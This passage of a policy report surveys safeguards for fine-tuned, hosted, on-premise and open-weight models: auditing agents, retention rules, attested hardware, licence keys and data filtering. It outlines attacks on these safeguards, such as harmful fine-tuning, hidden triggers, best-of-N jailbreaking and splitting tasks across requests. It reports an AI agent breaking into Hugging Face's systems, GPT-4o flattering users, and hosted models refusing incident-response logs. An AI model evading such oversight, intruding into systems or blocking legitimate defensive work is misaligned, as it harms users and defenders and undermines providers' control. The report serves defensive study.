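With this method, harmful answers stayed below 10% even after 100 passes over the data, but rose sharply when the learning rate was ten times the default. A provider using it should therefore cap the learning rate.

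The harmful examples in these tests paired openly harmful requests with compliant answers, which a safety-trained model can recognize. If each example looks harmless by itself, the model would probably give it a normal share. The shares also depend on the earlier special safety training, so a cloud company that can't change that training may get less protection from them.

Some defenses work entirely through the safety training done before customers fine-tune the model, so they suit a provider whose contracts forbid it to read customers' data. Akram and colleagues combined two of these defenses. Each step of the safety training then takes about four times the usual computation, but the developer does this training only once per model. The researchers tested the combination with ten prompts and a single run, which is far too little evidence for choosing a defense.

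### Testing, repair and monitoring

After training, the provider can test the model before the customer can use it. Microsoft's service simulates conversations with each fine-tuned model and blocks deployment if too many answers are harmful. It keeps only the verdict, "deployable" or "not deployable". This protects customers' privacy, but someone investigating an incident later couldn't tell from the record whether the model passed easily or narrowly.

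A provider's tests can also change without warning. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a model had failed OpenAI's tests after training on the same data and settings as an earlier model that had passed. A reply said OpenAI had since released an update to fix the problem. Customers should keep their own test results for each model version, and OpenAI advises them to run their own safety tests.

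The provider may be able to repair a model that fails. It has the fine-tuned weights and the aligned checkpoint, so it can use nearly any of the weight repairs described earlier, including one patch for all customers. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a customer can start a new job from a model it has already fine-tuned. The new training could undo the repair, so the provider may have to repair the same model more than once.

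The customer may also be able to go back to an earlier version of the model. OpenAI saves a checkpoint after each pass over the data and keeps the last three. If refusals weakened in the final pass, the customer can switch to the checkpoint before it. In a ten-pass job, however, OpenAI doesn't keep the first seven checkpoints.

Monitoring can detect attacks that tests missed. A model with a hidden trigger may pass every test, but the attacker eventually has to send the trigger to the provider's machines. OpenAI said in *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) that it ran automated safety tests on fine-tuned models continuously and monitored their use. Repeating the tests is worthwhile because a provider can add new attacks as it learns of them.

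If the provider detects misuse through monitoring, it can stop running the model. The customer never had the weights, so no copy remains elsewhere. But the customer still has the dataset and can take it to another provider.

### What each artifact is worth to an auditor

Egler and colleagues measured how much each artifact helps a provider detect a hostile job. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make eight hostile and five harmless models. An AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4, investigated each model 20 times with each set of tools and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10. Safeguards on the stronger Claude Opus 4 made it refuse some of the material. In nearly all the attacks, each training example looked harmless on its own, and some of the resulting models misbehaved only when prompted in a particular way.

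The table shows the share of hostile audits the agent detected at different levels of false alarms the provider accepts. The standard benchmark is the 330 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues used. In the tailored version, the agent rewrites those instructions to fit patterns it found in the customer's data.

| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
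|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to the original and fine-tuned models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Dataset | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Dataset and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Dataset, questions and standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Dataset, questions and tailored benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools, including summaries of the whole dataset and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
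| Dataset and questions, ten audits pooled | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The fine-tuning dataset was the most useful single artifact. An agent that could only question the models did hardly better than guessing, because it didn't know what to ask. The dataset also made the other tools more useful. At a 1% false-alarm rate, an agent that had the dataset and could question the models had a detection rate of 20.3%. Adding the standard benchmark raised this to 35.6%, and tailoring the benchmark raised it to 47.7%. An outside auditor with only API access is in roughly the same position as the agent that could only question the models, and should ask for the fine-tuning data before asking for more queries.

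Extra tools sometimes made the results worse. An agent that can question a model thoroughly will also find weaknesses in harmless models, since ordinary fine-tuning often damages refusals. One harmless model, trained on the low-resource language Kashmiri, sometimes answered harmful requests, though not very helpfully or coherently. A provider would consider flagging such a model a false alarm if it were looking for attackers, but might want the model flagged if it were looking for unsafe models.

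With all tools and no false alarms allowed, the agent detected few hostile models, but this result depends on very little data. The agent ran 100 audits of harmless models with each set of tools, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one audit. With all tools, a threshold of 9 out of 10 caused one false alarm and caught the hostile model in 90 of 160 audits. Avoiding that false alarm required a higher threshold, which only about ten of the 160 audits reached. The smaller tool set did better in this experiment, but one different score could have changed the ranking.

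Pooling several audits looks more promising. When another agent read ten audits of the same job and then investigated further, with no new tools, detection without false alarms rose from 5.6% to 49.4%. A single audit using the dataset and questions cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning job. A pooled audit would probably cost about a tenth as much as the job.

All these tools treat the models as black boxes. A provider also has the weights, so it could use probes and compare the two models' internals, which Egler and colleagues expect to improve detection. Their attempts to distract the agent with misleading data failed, but they warn that a sophisticated attacker might succeed. Attackers can also write data that the agent can't understand.

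### Rare attacks and false alarms

A detection rate of 56.2% at 1% false alarms sounds useful, but most of the alarms would still be false if hostile jobs are rare. Suppose a service receives 10,000 jobs, of which 20 are hostile. (The number 20 is an assumption, chosen to show the arithmetic.)

- **Hostile jobs caught:** 20 × 0.562 ≈ 11
- **Hostile jobs missed:** about 9
- **False alarms:** 9,980 × 0.01 ≈ 100

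Only about one alarm in ten would be real, so a provider that automatically banned every customer whose job raised an alarm would ban roughly nine honest customers for each attacker. It makes more sense to withhold the model while a person reviews the evidence. At an hour per case, reviewing the 111 alarms would take one person almost three working weeks, which a large provider can easily manage.

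Lowering the threshold is much less attractive. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the agent would catch about 12 of the hostile jobs instead of 11, but false alarms would rise from 100 to about 500. If the agent had only the dataset, it would catch about five of the hostile jobs at a 1% false-alarm rate.

The number of false alarms could differ a lot from 100. One false alarm in 100 audits is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, and even none in 100 is compatible with a rate of about 3%. The 100 audits also covered only five harmless models. Egler and colleagues chose some difficult ones, so a service whose customers mostly submit ordinary data might see fewer false alarms. A provider should measure the rate on its own traffic before using audits to block customers.

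Several defenses in a row should catch more attacks than one, but a provider can't estimate their combined miss rate by multiplying the individual rates. Data that passes a content filter because each example looks harmless may get through a training constraint for the same reason. Each additional check also produces its own false alarms.

### When customers can download the weights

Some services, such as Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker, give the customer the finished weights. Tinker fine-tunes open-weight models, according to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning*. The customer exports a checkpoint for use outside Tinker and receives a temporary download link for each file, according to Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints*. The customer can then merge the result into a complete model or keep it as an adapter, and upload either one to Hugging Face.

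Downloaded files remain usable after the download links expire. Customers can set an expiry date for a checkpoint stored on Tinker or delete it permanently, but neither step affects copies elsewhere. The export instructions include no safety test, though the company may run checks it doesn't describe there.

The table shows how a download affects each defense. The middle column lists what a provider could do, and Tinker doesn't necessarily do all of it.

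| Defense | Before the download | After the download |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Can refuse an account | End, because the customer can pass the files to anyone |
| Data screening | Can reject a dataset | Ends, because further training can happen elsewhere |
| Training constraints | Possible, if the customer's own training code allows them | End for any further training |
| Tests | Can delay the export until the model passes | Apply only to the exported version |
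| Repair | Can add a patch before export | The holder can remove it, and the provider can't add another |
| Monitoring | Covers use on the provider's machines | Ends |
| Withdrawal | Can delete the hosted copy or close the account | Can't recall downloaded copies |

A service that allows downloads should therefore finish screening and testing before it issues the link. Customers can also share a checkpoint inside Tinker, where other users can load it from its address. This is easier to control than sending people the files, because the owner can later stop sharing the checkpoint and the provider can still monitor its use on the service.

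Letting customers download the trained weights gives up less control when the original model is already open, because an attacker with enough hardware could train the public weights without Tinker. Refusing a job still denies the attacker cheap computing power and a convenient service, which matters somewhat for very large models. A service that let customers download a closed model would give up much more control.

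In early 2024, Stanford HAI, a university institute that studies AI, argued that the risks of closed models with a fine-tuning API are much closer to those of open models than participants in policy debates had assumed. Qi and colleagues' cheap attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo supports this for providers with weak defenses. However, a provider that keeps the weights can still monitor the model and shut it down.

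### OpenAI's withdrawal and what other providers offer

OpenAI is ending self-serve fine-tuning in three steps, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*:

- **May 7, 2026:** organizations that had never used fine-tuning could no longer start.
- **July 2, 2026:** organizations that hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days could no longer create new jobs.
- **January 6, 2027:** the remaining customers lose the ability to create new jobs.

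*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the reasons OpenAI emailed to developers. The company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better and that prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster, so it sees fewer uses that need fine-tuning.

Many existing fine-tuned models will also stop running soon. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and all their fine-tuned versions, on January 14, 2027. A customer who fine-tunes one of them on the last possible day can use the result for about a week. OpenAI had already scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini to shut down on October 23, 2026. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after it shuts down.

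Customers who replace fine-tuning with a better prompt no longer change the model's weights, so they can't weaken its refusals through training. Customers who move to an open model take on much of the testing, repair and monitoring that OpenAI used to do.

Other companies still offer fine-tuning of closed models. Sawers reported in May 2026 that customers could fine-tune Google's Gemini through the cloud service Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. The choice of models may be narrow. In a comparison from late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, listed five Gemini models that customers could fine-tune, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only one Claude model, the older and smaller Claude 3 Haiku.

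Besides the gated service for GPT-5, customers can still fine-tune some of OpenAI's other models through Microsoft. In February, Microsoft extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for current customers (davevoutila, 2026). In April, it announced that customers could train o4-mini from more than 13 cloud regions (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft sets separate retirement dates for training and for running fine-tuned models, so a customer should check both before starting a job.

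## Closed models run by a cloud host or on a customer's premises

Many customers use a closed model without fine-tuning it, either through a cloud company or on their own premises. The model may be identical in both cases, but a different party operates the serving stack in each and controls most of the safeguards outside the weights.

### Controls in the serving stack

The operator can use filters to block or redirect requests before they reach the model, and to block answers before they reach the user. According to AWS (Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business), when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters sent harmful prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and health to another model, Claude Opus 4.8.

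The operator can also limit how fast an account sends requests, close the account, keep logs, and restore an earlier version of the model. Casper and colleagues describe how OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update flattered users too much and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open model with over 3 million downloads a month, because other people hold copies of it.

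| Control | What the operator needs | What an API customer can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | The text of requests and answers | Add its own filters, but not remove the host's |
| Probes and steering | Activations | Nothing |
| Rate limits | A count of requests per account | Limit its own users |
| Bans | A way to tell users apart | Ban its own users |
| Logs | Storage, and permission to keep the text | Save what it sends and receives |
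| Rollback | An earlier version of the model | Ask for a fixed version, if the host offers one |

Bans work best when the host and the deployer cooperate. The host may see the tutoring company as a single account, so it can't tell which of 20,000 pupils is asking about explosives, and closing the account would cut off all of them. If the API accepts a user label, the company should send a different meaningless code for each pupil. The host can then report the pupil's code to the company, which can look up the pupil.

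Some hosts let customers add a security control to the system that serves the model. Forkast reports that in August 2026 Anthropic began testing Inference Hooks, which route a company's Claude Enterprise prompts through a security server that the company can run itself.

The company that bills the customer isn't always the one that hosts the model. AWS offered Fable 5 both through Amazon Bedrock, its service for running other developers' models, and through Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates (AWS, 2026). A customer can pay AWS for both services even though a different company runs the safeguards in each.

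### Misuse spread over many requests

A filter that judges one request at a time will miss some attacks. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt and hopes that one works. Suppose each variation has a 0.5% chance of success, independent of the others. The chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is

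1 − (1 − 0.005)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92

A party that has stored the prompts can see that one account has sent 500 versions of the same question, which a filter cannot detect if it discards each prompt after judging it.

Other attackers split a harmful task into parts that look harmless. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation aimed at about 50 organizations. One AI agent assigned work to others and saved stolen credentials from one session for use in the next. Someone reading a single request might see only routine network administration.

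A host can keep records that are less revealing than the full text. Anthropic, for example, keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with zero data retention, whose prompts and answers it normally doesn't store. These results show how often an account triggers a filter, but they are little help against an attack whose individual steps never trigger one.

### How the rule for Claude on Bedrock changed

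Until June 2026, prompts and answers for every Claude model on Bedrock stayed within AWS, and Anthropic never saw them. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, this guarantee had helped Bedrock pass customers' procurement and legal reviews.

On June 9, Anthropic changed the terms for its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and Mythos is available only to approved partners. The June version of AWS's *Data retention* listed `provider_data_share` as the only setting these models accepted, so customers had to choose it to use either model on Bedrock. AWS then shared the customer's prompts and the model's answers with Anthropic for up to 30 days. Anthropic also required human review. Earlier Claude models kept their old terms, and when Opus 4.8 answered a request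 that Fable's filters had declined, AWS did not share that answer with Anthropic.

The models had been available for three days when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the order but said the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. AWS also revoked access on Bedrock at Anthropic's request. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed that Fable 5 returned to Bedrock on July 1. The developer and the host could withdraw a model from all its customers at once because no customer had the weights.

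Customers had already objected to the data rule. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher whom InfoQ quotes, argued that Bedrock's whole value had been its neutral position between companies and model developers. Regulated companies would have to add Anthropic to their lists of data processors, amend contracts and review the legal basis for each use. A commenter who handled health data asked whether Anthropic would sign the agreement that US law requires before a company shares patient records. Farris also worried that US authorities could demand European customers' data from Anthropic. That risk already existed because AWS is also a US company, but a second company would now hold the data.

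AWS made matters worse by switching on the new setting at the same time as the models, without warning security teams. Some changes to the setting appeared in a different log from ordinary Bedrock activity, so a customer's existing alerts could miss them.

Anthropic answered that espionage, extortion and repeated jailbreak attempts become visible only across many requests. It said it had never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission. It also said that only a small group of approved staff could read flagged conversations, and that a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did. In its June statement, Anthropic acknowledged that the policy had "real costs" with customers but said it needed the data to study jailbreaks and limit their effects.

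This is a good argument for keeping records, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has to be the one to keep them. AWS already handled the traffic and could store it and run the same kind of analysis.

### The rule now in force

The current version of AWS's *Data retention* requires customers to choose a setting called `aws_review` for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. AWS itself now keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may review them, but does not share them with Anthropic. The old `provider_data_share` setting still works but no longer causes AWS to share anything. If a customer's setting allows no retention, Bedrock blocks requests to these models.

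Anthropic's pages are consistent on the main points. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the models subject to the rule, requires at least 30 days' retention by default on every platform. Anthropic adds that data from Bedrock stays in AWS and data from Google's service stays in Google Cloud. The arrangements for Fable in early December 2026 are as follows.

| Route | Who stores prompts and answers | Who may read them |
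|---|---|---|
| Directly from Anthropic, or Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Approved Anthropic reviewers, for example after a flag |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS reviewers |
| Bedrock, with temporary zero retention | Normally nobody | Normally nobody |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with customer storage | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer's staff |

The temporary exemption is for customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a newer programme. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* gives December 31, 2026 as the exemption's end date. Anthropic's live filters and enforcement systems still apply during the exemption, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption.

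AWS's *Data retention* page says that any request to these models may undergo human review, but *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* mentions such review only for traffic that a classifier has flagged. A customer with legally privileged documents should ask AWS for a contract that limits human review to flagged traffic.

The retention rule also varies by model on the same host. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier flags. AWS therefore stores much less private text, but it can't go back and review requests that seemed harmless when they arrived.

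A company that needs Fable for only part of its work can limit how much data AWS keeps. It can allow review for a single project on one of Bedrock's two interfaces. Allowing review doesn't make AWS keep data from models that permit zero retention, such as Opus 4.8. The account-wide setting applies to one cloud region at a time, but if the company lets AWS process requests in other regions, AWS stores the data there. Administrators can also stop staff from choosing a more permissive setting. AWS (2026) offers Fable 5.1 in its US government cloud as a Covered Model, so similar retention and review policies apply there.

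Moving the records to AWS met the objection about sharing data with Anthropic, but an attacker with accounts at Anthropic, AWS and Google now leaves part of the evidence with each company. Unless the three share warning signs, none of them may see enough of the attack to recognize it.

### Customer-held records

Some regulated companies couldn't accept review by AWS either, because their rules limit who may see legal, financial or medical information. In September 2026, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), developed with more than 100 customers. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a customer can store the records in its own cloud account, with its own encryption keys and access rules. The programme entered public beta in November.

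Automated systems search a rolling window of the stored traffic for serious misuse and signs of stolen credentials. When they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team collects the alert and investigates. Pogorelec reports that on Bedrock and Google's service, the cloud provider operates these safeguards and all the data stays in the provider's environment. No staff at Anthropic or the cloud provider can read the conversations.

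Anthropic calls this zero data retention because neither Anthropic nor the cloud provider keeps a copy of the records, but the records still exist. A company that has promised its clients that nobody will store their prompts therefore can't rely on the label.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now also has to provide staff to review alerts. A bank with an overnight security team can probably do so. A small tutoring company might leave an alert unread over a weekend, so AWS review could serve it better.

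EFS suits cases where the customer wants to catch the attacker, such as an outsider using a stolen password, a dishonest employee, or an AI agent that has broken into a database. It is weaker if the customer is the attacker, because the customer receives the alerts and controls the storage and the keys. A supplier should therefore stop serving any customer whose records the monitor can no longer read, and should receive at least a count of serious alerts.

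According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI is testing Private Safety Processing, which also looks for patterns across related requests but sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the prompts or answers behind it. Whether OpenAI can act fairly on such a signal depends on how much information it contains. A bare warning may justify a phone call to the customer, but closing a hospital's account would require better evidence.

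### Hugging Face and the blocked logs

A host's filters can also obstruct legitimate work. In July 2026 Hugging Face discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The attack began with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines, then spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its team had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyze.

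Hugging Face's team first sent the logs to leading models through commercial APIs. The logs contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers blocked the requests because their safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own machines. It reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days, and neither the logs nor the credentials in them left the company's systems.

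OpenAI later disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test, and it brought in outside groups to assess what had happened (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* argues that the hosted models could do the work, but their providers couldn't check who was asking or where the logs came from. OpenMined, a nonprofit, proposes that customers attach proof of their identity, the data's origin and their purpose, so that a provider could make a narrow exception. It develops technology for this, so it has a stake in that explanation. It doesn't report a test in which such proof changed a provider's decision.

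A host can also make exceptions in advance. AWS says Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 without the limits on cybersecurity and related subjects, and that it is available to a small group of vetted customers. A security team could use such a model to respond to an attack, but it would have to apply for access well beforehand. Hugging Face recommends that, before an incident occurs, defenders choose and check a capable model they can run themselves.

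This is one company's experience with one set of logs, and a different provider might have accepted them. Hugging Face says it isn't arguing against safeguards on hosted models. Attackers can run GLM-5.2 without a host's filters as easily as defenders can. An easy precaution is to send last year's attack logs to the hosted model before an incident and check whether it accepts them.

### What a supplier gives up on the customer's premises

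Several developers license closed models for use on customers' premises. Google sells Gemini on machines for customers' data centers, including machines with no internet connection. Mistral and Cohere also license models that customers can run privately.

The supplier knows who its customers are and can enforce a contract against them, which the publisher of open weights usually can't do with people who download a model. But the supplier loses much of its practical control, especially if the machines running the model have no outside connection.

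| What the supplier wants to do | Cloud host | On premises, connected | On premises, disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice misuse | From the host's records, if the contract allows | From reports the machines send | From whatever the customer hands over |
| Update a filter | At once, for every customer | When the customer's machines accept the update | When someone carries the update in |
| Suspend the model | At once | At the next licence check | When the licence expires, if the software enforces it |

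Any customers running Fable 5 on disconnected machines in June could have kept using it after Anthropic disabled the hosted version. The US government might have ordered them to stop, but neither Anthropic nor AWS could have shut off their copies.

Licensed weights can also leak. Miqu-70B, the Mistral model that the lineage tests traced to Llama 2, became public in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. After such a leak, the supplier has no more control over the weights than if it had published them, and the licence binds only the customer they leaked from.

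### Encrypted weights and attested hardware

The simplest protection is to encrypt the weights file on disk. This stops someone who steals the disk from reading the weights, but not the customer's administrator. Ordinary processors have to decrypt the weights before using them, so an administrator with full control of the machine can copy the decrypted weights from memory.

Confidential computing closes part of this gap with processors that keep a protected area of memory encrypted and block even the machine's own operating system from reading it. The supplier releases the key only after a check called remote attestation:

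1. The customer's machine loads the supplier's serving software into the protected area.
2. The processor calculates a hash of that software and its settings.
3. The processor signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. The supplier's key server checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved versions.
5. If both are correct, the server sends the decryption key directly to the protected area.

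The supplier can include its filters, probes and rate limits in the approved software. If an administrator deletes a filter, the software's hash changes and the server withholds the key. The supplier can also leave out any function for exporting or training the weights, so the customer can use the model but can't fine-tune it to remove its refusals.

If an independent auditor has inspected the software behind an approved hash, the customer can use the same check to confirm that its machines run exactly that version. A monitor could then read every prompt on the premises and send out only a count of serious alerts, and the customer wouldn't have to rely on the supplier's promise that it sends nothing else.

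Attestation also has weaknesses that matter more in the customer's building than in a cloud data center. Researchers have extracted secrets from several kinds of protected processor by attaching equipment to the memory. A hostile customer has physical access to the machine and can work on it unobserved for as long as it wants. A flaw in the approved software can also expose the weights. The supplier can remove the flawed version from its approved list, but a disconnected machine that already has the key will keep running it.

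Attested hardware protects well against a careless administrator or a dishonest employee with ordinary access, but a government or a large company with a hardware laboratory might defeat it.

### Licence keys

A licence key limits how long the software will run. A connected machine can fetch a new key from the supplier every few days, and a disconnected one can use a signed file with an expiry date. The supplier suspends a customer by no longer issuing keys.

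The length of the licence determines how quickly a refusal to renew takes effect. With a fixed 30-day licence, a supplier that discovers misuse at a random moment waits 15 days on average, and at most 30, for the current key to expire. With a one-year licence, the average wait is about six months. The supplier can also make renewal depend on installing the latest filters, so that a customer cannot postpone updates forever.

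Short licences can also cause harm. If a hospital relies on the model and a network fault blocks a renewal, staff may lose access mid-shift. A grace period of a few days would prevent this, but it would also give a hostile customer a few more days of use. The supplier might allow the grace period for ordinary faults and cancel it only by a separate signed order, but the machine must be connected to receive that order.

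On an ordinary computer, a skilled administrator can remove the licence check from the software or set the clock back. A licence key therefore works against a hostile customer only if protected hardware runs the check and has a clock that the customer can't change. Without those protections, the key is mainly a reminder for customers that intend to comply.

### Split inference

In split inference, the customer's machine runs some of the model's layers and the supplier's machine runs the rest. For example, the customer's machine might run the first ten layers of a 32-layer model and send the resulting activations to the supplier's machine, which runs the other 22 layers and returns the next token.

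The supplier keeps most of the model's weights and can suspend the customer immediately by refusing to run the layers it holds. It can also update those layers, as long as they still work with the customer's part, and use probes on them to look for misuse. The customer can't switch these probes off because it can't produce an answer without the supplier.

The arrangement is slow. Generating each token requires computation on both machines, so a network delay of 40 milliseconds per token adds 20 seconds to a 500-token answer. It also sends far more data than an ordinary API. If each token has 4,096 activations and each activation takes two bytes, a 2,000-token prompt becomes about 16 megabytes, compared with about 8 kilobytes for the text itself.

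The customer also gets less privacy than it might expect. Activations from early layers retain a lot of information about the text, and researchers have shown that someone who knows the model can often reconstruct a prompt from them. A bank that can't let its supplier read client records may therefore not be allowed to send activations computed from them either.

The supplier has to decide how many layers to keep. If it keeps only one or two, a determined customer could collect many of their inputs and outputs and train replacements. Keeping more layers makes this harder, but it also makes the arrangement more like an ordinary hosted model with an unusually large and slow connection. The arrangement also requires a permanent link to the supplier, so it can't be used at a disconnected site.

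### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with numbers it can't decrypt. In one early scheme, Paillier encryption, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of the sum of the original numbers, and raising an encrypted number to the power w gives an encryption of the original number multiplied by w.

Suppose a very small model has two weights, 3 and 2, and the customer's input is (4, 5). The customer encrypts the inputs as E(4) and E(5), and the host calculates

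E(4)³ × E(5)² = E(3 × 4 + 2 × 5) = E(22)

The customer decrypts the result and gets 22 without seeing the host's weights. The host has applied those weights without seeing the input.

Besides computing weighted sums, a language model multiplies activations by one another and applies nonlinear functions. Newer schemes can handle these operations by replacing the functions with approximations, but each step adds noise to the encrypted numbers, and the machine has to run a computationally intensive procedure to reduce the noise before it spoils the answer. Casper and colleagues put the limit for existing tools at tens of millions of parameters, which is far too low for current models. A model with 8 billion parameters is roughly 80 to 800 times as large.

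Even if the cost falls, encrypted prompts would stop the host from monitoring use. The host could run a misuse filter on the encrypted text, but the filter's verdict would also be encrypted with the customer's key, and a hostile customer would not report it. The parties could split the key so that neither could decrypt a verdict alone, but they would then need rules about when to decrypt one, and the customer could still refuse to help.

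The supplier can instead set up the encryption so that only it can encrypt inputs, as in the encrypted release that Casper and colleagues describe. The supplier then sees every request and can refuse any of them. But the customer has to send its prompts off-site, so it loses the main benefit of an on-premise licence.

### What the licence has to settle

Attested hardware with a short licence is currently the most practical choice for a large model on a customer's premises, but it leaves several decisions to the contract. If the customer keeps the only logs, the contract should specify what they contain, how long the customer keeps them, and who may read them after an incident. It should also name the person who answers alerts and set a deadline for installing urgent updates, perhaps two days for a connected site and two weeks for a disconnected one.

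The contract should also specify who may relax a filter. A security team in Hugging Face's position might need to turn its filters off for one investigation, and it can't wait a week for approval. The supplier could issue a signed exception in advance. It would apply to a few named staff, last 48 hours and be recorded in the log.

These terms work only if the customer intends to follow them. If the supplier has serious doubts about the customer, and the model could help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid, the supplier should refuse an on-premise licence and offer access through a cloud host instead, so that someone other than the customer keeps the records and can stop the model.

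## Open weights: before and after release

A developer that publishes its weights can't later refuse to renew anyone's access, as the supplier of an on-premise licence can. It therefore has to do most of its safety work before release, while it alone holds the weights, the pretraining data and the software that trained the model. It can then filter the data, train the model to resist tampering, test what an attacker could turn the model into, and open access in stages. After release, safety depends mainly on the people who run the copies.

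### Filtering the pretraining data

Refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to remove the refusals. Data filtering tries to stop the model from learning that knowledge at all. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They wanted to keep out facts related to biological weapons, and they measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of relevant but fairly harmless science. Their filter has two steps:

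1. A language model lists key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. The filter searches every training document for these terms and keeps any document with fewer than two. About 92% of pretraining documents pass at this step.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the rest and removes those that seem dangerous.

The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computing needed to train a model. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed everything the word list had flagged, which was 8.4% of pretraining documents. They observed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

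The team then tried to teach the models the missing facts by fine-tuning them on the same 24,453 documents. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as the post-training defenses in the comparison withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't teach them the facts either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defense that trains a model to scramble its activations when it processes harmful text. A company that carelessly fine-tunes a filtered model may weaken its refusals, but it probably won't teach the model the knowledge that was filtered out.

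The 10,000 steps are a modest barrier to a determined attacker. The attack ran for about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost under $150 at an assumed $4 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps can easily run thousands more. They expect good training data to be harder to get, since WMDP's makers spent over $200,000 on their datasets and tests. An attacker who obtains someone else's dataset avoids that expense. The filter also had an unusual advantage, because its word list came from documents chosen to match the test. A developer worried about real weapons has to decide what counts as dangerous without such a guide.

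The main weakness of filtering is that a model can still use facts supplied in its prompt, even if it never learned them. When the researchers gave filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer, the models answered questions about biological threats well. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at this, but no defense stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the document. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who has found the right document could read it themselves. The model may still help someone who can't understand the document. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether a large model without expert knowledge is worse at finding and using such documents.

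Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behavior. Removing toxic text from the training data doesn't reliably make a model harder to turn toxic, perhaps because being abusive doesn't require precise facts. Cybersecurity is also difficult to filter, because a good programming assistant needs to know how software fails, whereas it can do without papers on virology. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

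### Weaker and newer results

Filtering achieved less when OpenAI trained gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the company cut several biology-related datasets by about half. They trained gpt-oss and o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability without these cuts, to stop refusing requests, then compared the two on biology tests. Gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict.

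A likely explanation is that many facts appear in more than one document, so a model can still learn most of them from half the data. But the two models may differ in other ways, and without a version of gpt-oss trained on the full data, the comparison can't isolate the effect of filtering. Readers therefore learn little from a developer's statement that it "filtered" its data unless the developer also reports how much it removed and what the model still knows.

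*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) covers models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters. Removing viral proteins from their training data made them worse at modelling viral proteins but not other proteins, and the loss tended to be greater in larger models. This suggests that, at least for biology models, greater size does not help a model work out missing facts from the remaining data.

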